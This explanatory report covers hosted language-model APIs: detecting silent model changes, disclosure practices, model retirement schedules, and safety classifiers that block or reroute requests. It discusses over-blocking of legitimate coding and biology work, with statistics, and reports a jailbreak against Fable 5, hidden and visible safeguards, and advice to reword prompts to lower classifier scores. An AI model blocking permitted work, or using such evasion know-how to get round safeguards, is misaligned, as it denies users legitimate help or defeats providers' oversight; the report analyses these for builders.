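The averages differ by 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so *S* = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15 (the next highest is about 0.09), so *p* = 2/20 = 0.10. The responses from the two periods don't overlap, but three from each period are too few to reach the usual 5% threshold. With ten from each period, there are 184,756 possible divisions, and the same lack of overlap would give a p-value near 0.00001.

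Chauvin and colleagues compared the three methods on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each, with changes that ranged from drastic to tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning. They report accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a method scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for a monitor that sends each prompt once an hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

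| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (100 algebra questions) | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the difference in accuracy between the first and last rows is less certain because their intervals overlap. Model Equality Testing does badly here partly because so many of the changes are small. When weights were deleted at random or by size, it reliably detected the change only once about half were gone. The benchmark detected it at about one in 16, and log-probability tracking at one in 1,024 or fewer. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that barely changes most weights.

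### What the monitoring found

Because a request costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They did not use the p-value to raise alarms because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint per year. An *S* of 1.0 means that the probabilities moved by a typical factor of about 2.7, so a change like the one in the invented example would not have been reported.

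They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Time in the table is the sum over all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per year | Changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
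| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

On average, an endpoint changed noticeably a little less than once a year. The figures for single providers are based on few events. For example, OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 years of tracking, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 a year.

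Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Publishing the weights evidently doesn't make a hosted copy stable, since the host can still alter how it runs them. Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, closed models changed about 0.3 times a year and open-weight ones about 1.1 times. This is mildly reassuring for customers of closed models, although the ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

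Most of these changes are unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, at Chutes, was probably trivial. The probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, which suggests a change only in how the software turns tokens into text.

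A more basic limit of the method is that most services don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 710 endpoints answered a test request, and 164 of them (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. Providers can also stop accepting one-token requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could also evade detection by recognising the prompt "x" and answering it with the old model. Finally, one token of output won't reveal every change, such as a setting that shortens only long answers.

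### When a service returns only text

Several newer methods work without log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's most probable first token. At temperature zero, where the software takes the most probable token, such a prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The researchers find these prompts by sending short random ones three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer.

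In similar tests on nine small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. On live services, the researchers found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog records one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters.

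All 131 endpoints were cheap, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest closed models. The method cannot monitor some of those models because it needs a temperature at or near zero, and OpenAI does not accept custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra. It also failed on two endpoints where the host hid the model's reasoning, because the monitor did not have access to the first token.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes a larger sample, sending 800 short requests every few hours. It converts each answer into a vector of numbers and compares the sets of vectors with a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence over successive tests, which is another way to keep repeated testing from producing false alarms. In a trial on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, its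 version, the inference software and the numerical precision one at a time, and the monitor detected each change at the next sample. It needed 18 samples to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Their monitoring also produced one of the few alarms that a provider has explained. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model's weights had not changed. None of these methods can distinguish a new model from new hardware, so a customer who gets an alarm still has to find out whether the change matters.

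Customers who buy through a reseller can detect a change more easily, because they can compare the reseller's service with the provider's own endpoint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask both services to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Each model tends to favour certain options, so the two sets of choices should match if the model is the same. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents in total on the four models they priced. A mismatch doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, since even a small configuration change can cause one.

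### What providers disclose, and what they allow

Customers would not need to detect changes themselves if providers reported them reliably. OpenAI used to return a value called system_fingerprint with each response and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each name, including the dated snapshots, returned between 37 and 223 different values. No single value appeared in more than 18.8% of a model's responses.

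The values probably track servers and software more than behaviour. One of the six names, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, had 129 values in those two months, but log-probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December 2025. Whatever the values track, a signal that changes this often is useless as an alarm. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer API.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on their Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what providers disclose after release. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%). OpenAI scored highest (23) and Meta lowest (8). One person did all the scoring and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody independently scored the providers a second time. The total also adds together very different things, so the individual answers are more useful than the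 ranking.

All nine providers offer versioned names and seven publish numerical results from safety tests, but none lets an outsider check that the served model is the one tested. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't say in the report which dated version produced the numbers. Only Anthropic identifies the model it tested as a fixed version that customers can call, but some of its figures come from internal versions.

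It is technically possible for a customer to detect a change if the model runs inside sealed hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings, because any change would alter the record. Ristea and Mavroudis, who describe this method, acknowledge that it would take substantial engineering, and only the provider can do it.

Contracts may limit what customers can test. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly, forbidding use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid only certain competing uses, which a provider could stretch to cover benchmarking. A company that tests whether its own product still works seems to run little risk under these narrower clauses. A rival laboratory, or a researcher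 who publishes comparisons, has more reason to worry, since Anthropic relied on such a clause when it cut off OpenAI in 2025. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research.

### Regression tests and compatibility gates

After an alarm signals a change, the builder needs to know whether the product still works. Software engineers check this with regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of tasks after every change. Chishti and colleagues adapt the practice to hosted models. The builder first writes down requirements with thresholds and groups the test prompts by what would go wrong if they failed. For a coding assistant, over 95% of the database code might have to pass its tests, all structured output might have to be valid, and no code might contain a known security flaw. A compatibility gate compares each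 group's results with its threshold and holds back a model update if any group falls short.

Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models by hand with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, but tasks with structured output often broke. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Because these were openly different models, the trial shows that the tests can catch incompatibilities, but it doesn't show that silent updates cause them. The only possible sign of a silent change was that Claude Sonnet 4 got a database function right one day and partly wrong the next. The researchers suspect an infrastructure change, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it too.

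Chance also makes the thresholds hard to set. If a model passes 97% of such tasks in the long run and the gate requires more than 95% on 100 prompts, the model will fail the gate about 18% of the time without having changed. Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition. Kaplan recommends running the tests twice on the same model before using them, so that the builder knows how large a difference noise alone can produce, and stating the smallest change the tests could detect.

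If a new version of an ordinary code library fails a builder's tests, the builder can keep using the old version, which is still on their disk. If a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name, customers are already using the new version when the tests fail, and the old one may no longer be available. The builder can rewrite prompts, switch to another model or complain, and dated measurements make a complaint harder to dismiss. Researchers can also use the date of the change to decide which results to rerun. But only the provider can roll the system back, and Lambda and Nebius would not say what had changed. The builder can refuse an upgrade that fails the tests only if the provider releases it under a new name and leaves the old version running. Even then, the builder can stay on the old version only until the provider retires it.

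## Scheduled retirement of models

Providers often retire a snapshot little more than a year after releasing it. Retirement is easier to plan for than other ways of losing a model because providers usually announce the date. Any product that stays on closed models long enough will go through a retirement, probably several.

Providers retire models largely to free up computing capacity. A model with few remaining users still needs machines that hold its weights in memory, and the provider would rather use those machines for newer models.

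### From notice to failed request

On 5 June 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement. For those 61 days the model was what Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls "deprecated", meaning that it still worked but Anthropic advised customers to move. Since 5 August, requests for Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API have returned a 404 (not found) error. Other providers follow much the same sequence, although OpenAI calls the final date a shutdown and Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls it end-of-life.

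Providers send these notices to their own customers, but many people depend on a model through another company's product. The automation platform Make lets its users build workflows that call Claude. Make warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they picked another model in each one.

Some providers redirect requests for a retired model to its replacement. From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and bills them at that model's rates, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Microsoft's Azure cloud moves standard deployments to the replacement automatically unless the customer has opted out, in which case the deployment stops working. Amazon's Bedrock never migrates customers,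 so requests for a retired model fail.

Automatic replacement can avoid an outage, but it puts the product on a model that the builder may never have tested, much as a moving alias does. Requests may also fail after the switch. Google's list of breaking changes between Gemini 2.5 Pro and its replacement includes new checks on tool calls, a different setting for how long the model thinks, and the removal of sampling settings such as temperature.

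### The published terms

The table compares the terms of five providers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cover their own APIs, and Google's cover the Gemini API.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Typical life | Fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No stated minimum; 16 months for GPT-5 | End with the base model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 12 to 15 months for models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No published terms |
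| Google | No fixed period | 5 to 18 months in recent cases | Ended with the base model for Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Azure | 60 days | 18 months; 12 for newer OpenAI models | Up to a year longer than the base model |
| Bedrock | 6 months for most models; 45 days for some new ones | At least 12 months for models launched before September 2026 | Existing deployments run until the base model ends |

Microsoft promises to keep models available on Azure for 18 months, but in its June 2026 schedule, every generally available OpenAI model launched since December 2025 retires about 12 months after launch.

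Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period for retiring models, but it now gives little more than that. It gave developers 189 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 3, and between 60 and 62 days for the six retirements it has announced since December 2025.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave GPT-5 customers exactly six months, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. The six-month promise appears to cover both models, and OpenAI lists no reason for giving only three months.

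AWS promises at least six months' notice before retiring models launched before September 2026, under its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, but it gave 34 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku in its Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore regions. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's own page for the notice period. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, follows OpenAI's terms, including the exception for safety and compliance.

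Google gives the least warning. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and was already redirecting that model's requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 1 December, it gave two weeks' notice that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon and Carbon take the same request format and cost the same per token, but Carbon can think for longer on hard tasks, so its answers may cost more and arrive later.

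### How long models last

Each lifespan below starts on the model's release date, or on the date in the snapshot's name if the provider's page gives no release date. For Claude models, the date in the name is usually a few days before the public launch. The lifespan ends when the provider's own API stops serving the model, whether later requests fail or are redirected to another model.

| Model | Start | End | Months |
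|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 4.7 |

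Lifespans in the table fall from over two years for models released in 2024 to a few months for one released in 2026. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because a model released in 2026 can appear in the table only if it had a short life. Some older models were also short-lived. For example, Google Cloud retired the first stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after its release in May 2024. Anthropic's record is better evidence of a real change, because its 2024 models mostly lasted well over a year, while the 2025 models that it has retired or given a final date have lifespans of 12 to 15 months.

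Providers can also postpone a retirement, which gives builders more time. Google Cloud originally listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then moved it to 16 October in its April *Vertex AI release notes*. Google's *Gemini deprecations* describes its listed dates as the earliest possible ones. A builder who hurried to meet the June date did the work months earlier than necessary, but could not have known that at the time.

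### Retired in one place, running in another

Each host sets its own retirement schedule. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Bedrock served it in most regions until 10 September. In Mumbai, Seoul, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, Bedrock's end date was 13 November, and in Canada it was 27 November, 221 days after Anthropic's.

The gap was wider for Cohere's Command R. Abraham and Bucknall found that Cohere retired the March 2024 version from its own API on 15 September 2025, while Bedrock served it until 19 August 2026, about eleven months longer. They found no public notice that reconciled the two dates.

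A host may retire a model before or after its developer does. Under its June 2026 schedule, Azure keeps GPT-5 until 6 February 2027, 57 days after OpenAI shuts it down, but retires GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI does.

A builder whose model is being retired often can't move to another host that still offers it, because hosts close old models to new customers before retiring them. Azure stops accepting new customers for a model 12 months after launch. Bedrock does so when the notice period starts, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. By the time Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, Bedrock had already closed it to new customers in all but a few regions, such as Mumbai.

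Customers who keep using a retiring model may also pay more, because Bedrock's older terms let the model's developer raise the price once the model is three months into its notice period.

### What a fine-tuned version is worth afterwards

When a provider retires a closed model, fine-tuned versions of it normally stop working too, and the builder keeps only the training examples. According to a customer's post on Google's forum titled *Vertex*, Google emailed its cloud customers in 2025 that it would discontinue Gemini 1.0 Pro, "including all fine-tuned versions".

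OpenAI is also ending its self-serve fine-tuning service, which would have let builders reuse their training examples on a successor model. It has accepted no new organisations since May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. Eight days later, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every version that customers have tuned from them. Builders who used those versions will still have their examples but no self-serve way to train another OpenAI model on them, so they will have to get similar behaviour by prompting a newer model.

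Azure gives customers more time. It will serve fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 1 October 2027, a year after the base model, and existing customers can train new ones until at least April 2027. The Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had sent trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. When Microsoft first promised longer support in 2025, it explained that some customers lacked the capacity to retrain and evaluate in the few months left.

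### What the move costs

A migration can be as simple as changing a model's name in one line of code, but the builder also has to fix anything the new model rejects. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 accepts a custom temperature, but its recommended replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, returns an error. A program that sets temperature will fail until somebody removes the setting and finds another way to control how much the answers vary.

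The builder then has the larger job of finding out whether the product still works. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a guide to testing AI systems in companies, that prompts specify a system's behaviour, so teams should keep them under version control and retest them whenever the model changes. Testing takes time, and the builder may not know early on which model to test. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that a better one might appear. Customers who have reserved capacity on Azure may have only about 30 days to test it there.

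An early recommendation can be just as unhelpful. In its June 2026 schedule, Azure suggested that customers replace GPT-4o mini, due to end on 1 October, with GPT-4.1 mini, due to end on 14 October. On Google's developer forum, a customer asked in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro* what to move a live product to when the next generation existed only as previews. In June Google was still recommending a preview model as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually went to a model from Google's cheaper Flash line.

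On 30 November 2026, OpenAI will close its evaluation tools, which customers used to compare models on their own tasks, and its store of reusable prompts. It gave almost six months' notice and told customers to move their prompts back into their own code. Customers who kept their tests with OpenAI will have to move those as well.

There is little hard evidence on how well products work after moving to a replacement model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all tell customers to test the replacement, but their retirement pages give no figures for how often a migrated application still works. Badagi and colleagues explain why retesting is necessary but don't measure what it costs. The trial by Chishti and colleagues suggests that problems are likely with structured output, and the 2023 ChatGPT study showed that a prompt that helps with one snapshot can stop helping with the next. Neither study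 followed a working product through a migration while a competent team repaired what broke.

If models last about 13 months, a product that uses three of them, released at different times, must replace one roughly every four months. Anthropic's notice period gives the builder 60 days for each replacement. That is comfortable for a small product with good tests, but it may be very short for a hospital or bank that must formally approve each change.

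### Research on models that no longer run

Researchers often cannot substitute a successor for a retired model. For example, nobody can check a study of GPT-4o's behavior by running GPT-6.

The best-known case is Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code that researchers could use for free. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that access would end three days later. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and objected that independent researchers would no longer be able to assess or build on the results. After protests, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access.

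Notice periods have grown since then, but the problem remains. Kirgis and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-5 to grade the chatbot conversations in their 2026 study of delusions. OpenAI's API stops serving GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, a month later. Chishti and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 had changed from one day to the next, but Anthropic retired that model in June 2026, so anyone investigating the suspected change further can work only from saved answers.

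Other researchers can use saved answers to check the scoring, regrade old conversations with a newer model or look for errors in the analysis. But they can't ask the retired model a new question, so they can't test whether a different prompt would have changed the result, which was the main dispute about the ChatGPT study. They also can't run an old model on a new benchmark, which leaves gaps in any long-term measurement of progress. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement.

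The count for Codex covers one model that was available for less than two years, when far fewer people worked on language models. Many more papers probably depend on GPT-4o, though people may want to rerun only a small share of them.

### Attempts to soften retirement

Public protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT by six months for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed the model from the application on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5 there. Many users had become attached to GPT-4o's manner and complained loudly. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. API customers, who had not lost the model in August, could keep using its dated snapshots for another eleven months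 after February.

Business customers can sometimes pay for more time. OpenAI says some developers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Both options depend on negotiation, so a small company cannot count on them.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express about retirement, partly because it is unsure whether they have moral status. It tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a pilot page of guidance for people moving between models.

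The promise to keep weights prevents a model from being lost to everybody, but it does not by itself restore service to a customer whose requests are failing. Storing the weights is cheap, and the model was retired because it was expensive to serve. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paid subscribers of its chat application and, on request, through the API. The company says it intends to grant requests liberally, so researchers can probably still study the model. Anthropic has made no such commitment for its other models, and a business would be unwise to build on access that it has to ask for.

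Customers of open-weight models don't depend on such promises. Bedrock stopped serving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 7 July 2026, but the model's users could switch to a downloaded copy.

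## Refusals, fallbacks and access tiers set by policy

A customer can keep the same account, model name and pinned snapshot and still lose capability, because the provider also decides which requests the model will answer. The loss is usually partial. For example, a coding assistant may work on most files but fail on one that handles passwords.

### From a score to an answer

A safety classifier scores each request, or each stretch of an answer, for how likely it is to fall into a forbidden category. If the score is above a threshold the provider has set, the provider's software blocks the request, sends it to a weaker model or holds it for a slower check. Otherwise, the main model answers.

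Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding service receives 100,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones in a day.

| Block scores above | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 30 more harmful requests but blocks 900 more legitimate ones, or 30 for every harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks another 4,000 legitimate ones, or about 440 for each. At every setting, most blocked requests come from legitimate users because harmful requests are so rare.

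These percentages understate the effect on agents, because one repair can take 50 requests. If the service blocks 1% of legitimate requests at random, about 40% of 50-request sessions will contain at least one block, and at 5% about 92% will. In practice, however, blocks cluster. A session on login code may trigger the classifier repeatedly while one on page layout hardly ever does, so a few customers lose much of the service and most notice nothing.

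Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the provider has to retrain the classifier to better separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. If a retrained version still missed one harmful request but blocked 750 legitimate ones instead of 5,000, wrongful blocks would fall by 85% without letting more harmful requests through. The provider can also change what it counts as harmful. Anthropic has done all three with its Fable models.

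### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers block plainly dangerous cybersecurity requests, such as one for a chain of working exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers do, and a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, so that it could release the model's other capabilities widely.

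The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks are narrow. One that gets a request slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only the margin, where the content is unlikely to do harm. Without a margin, it would reach content the provider actually wants to block.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report led to a government order that took the model offline, and Anthropic then trained another classifier to block the technique. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags benign coding requests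 more often, which led to the complaints in July, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

The 99% figure covers a single technique, and it is unclear how much protection the block provided. When Anthropic tested other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A blocked request therefore goes to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work unless its own safeguards stop it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the Amazon report, but if its tests are right, the block gave programmers more false alarms and denied attackers very little. The best argument for the block is that a margin is only useful if the provider defends it, since an attacker who gets into the margin may learn how to go further.

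Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Builders could then face a stricter filter with almost no notice because of another user's jailbreak.

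### Loosening the filters

Anthropic disclosed in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that it had launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. The users who complained in July about blocked biology questions had therefore probably run into that original filter.

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Legitimate work in biology often looks dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

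Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define which content is allowed or blocked, and added detailed exemptions for benign uses. It consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

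Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity filter in September with Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of the company's coding agent to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets customers use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models.

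### How often legitimate work gets blocked

No provider discussed here publishes the share of legitimate requests that its filters stop, the figure a builder would most like to have. Anthropic's 85% and 60% are reductions from undisclosed starting points. In August Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it described the figure as covering benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. In February 2026, OpenAI said only that it expected its cybersecurity filter to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could still be a large share of one security company's traffic.

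One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Opus 5. If Fable's stricter safeguards account for its whole gap with Mythos, they removed 5.1 points of Mythos's 8.6-point lead over Opus 5. This is a single test with no margin of error given, and it may contain more security-related tasks than ordinary programming does.

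The effect of a block also depends on whether another model takes over. In most of Anthropic's tests, an Opus model finished the task, but on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, any task in which the safeguards intervened scored zero. A product whose builder has not set up a fallback will behave more like the OSWorld case.

User reports show what kinds of work trigger the filters. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, posted on its public issue tracker. Common triggers included login code, network protocols, browser cookies and debugging software containers. The filters flagged one user who was reorganising a user interface and another who was taking part in a machine-learning competition. These reports cannot show how often the filters flag requests, because users whose requests go through have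 no reason to file a report.

Vaughan advises developers to state a defensive purpose in their prompts and project files. OpenAI also suggests focusing a request on a defensive outcome, but warns that rewording a request neither changes whether it is allowed nor guarantees an answer. A builder who follows this advice adds text to the scaffold only to lower a classifier's score, and that text may stop working when the provider retrains the classifier.

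### Notified and unannounced rerouting

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only the newest test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the switch. OpenAI promised that its other programs would do so within days.

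On 12 February a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging, found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer, and posted the log in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News thread. The user later wrote that the problem was back, apparently even after verifying their identity with OpenAI. OpenAI had published the policy and the log contained the true model name, but a user without the new notice would have discovered the substitution only if they already suspected something.

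Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that ChatGPT could switch models for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. He said that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier described such routing as a response to "acute distress", a much narrower condition. Paying customers who had chosen a particular model could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. They were not getting the model they had selected, though the extra care may well be an improvement, as GPT-4's growing reluctance to answer sensitive questions was in 2023.

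At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard against AI-development requests that was even harder to detect. The system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals while it computes, or applying a small amount of fine-tuning (excerpted in Willison, 2026). A customer could not have told a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

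Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its boundary, so the provider has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. By that reasoning, when Anthropic gave in to the protests and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, customers could see when the safeguard was triggered but would also get more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, went further, proposing in a quote published by Fortune that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work itself and let everyone else have access.

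OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5.6. When a request looks risky, an automated check runs while the user waits, and OpenAI then either continues the answer or removes it. It shows a message, sometimes with the option to retry on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and says the check will not switch models without telling the user. After many risky-looking requests, OpenAI can temporarily apply the check to everything the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models.

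| Case | Where a flagged request goes | How the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | GPT-5 or another reasoning model | Asks the chatbot |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Reads the logs or has the newest client |
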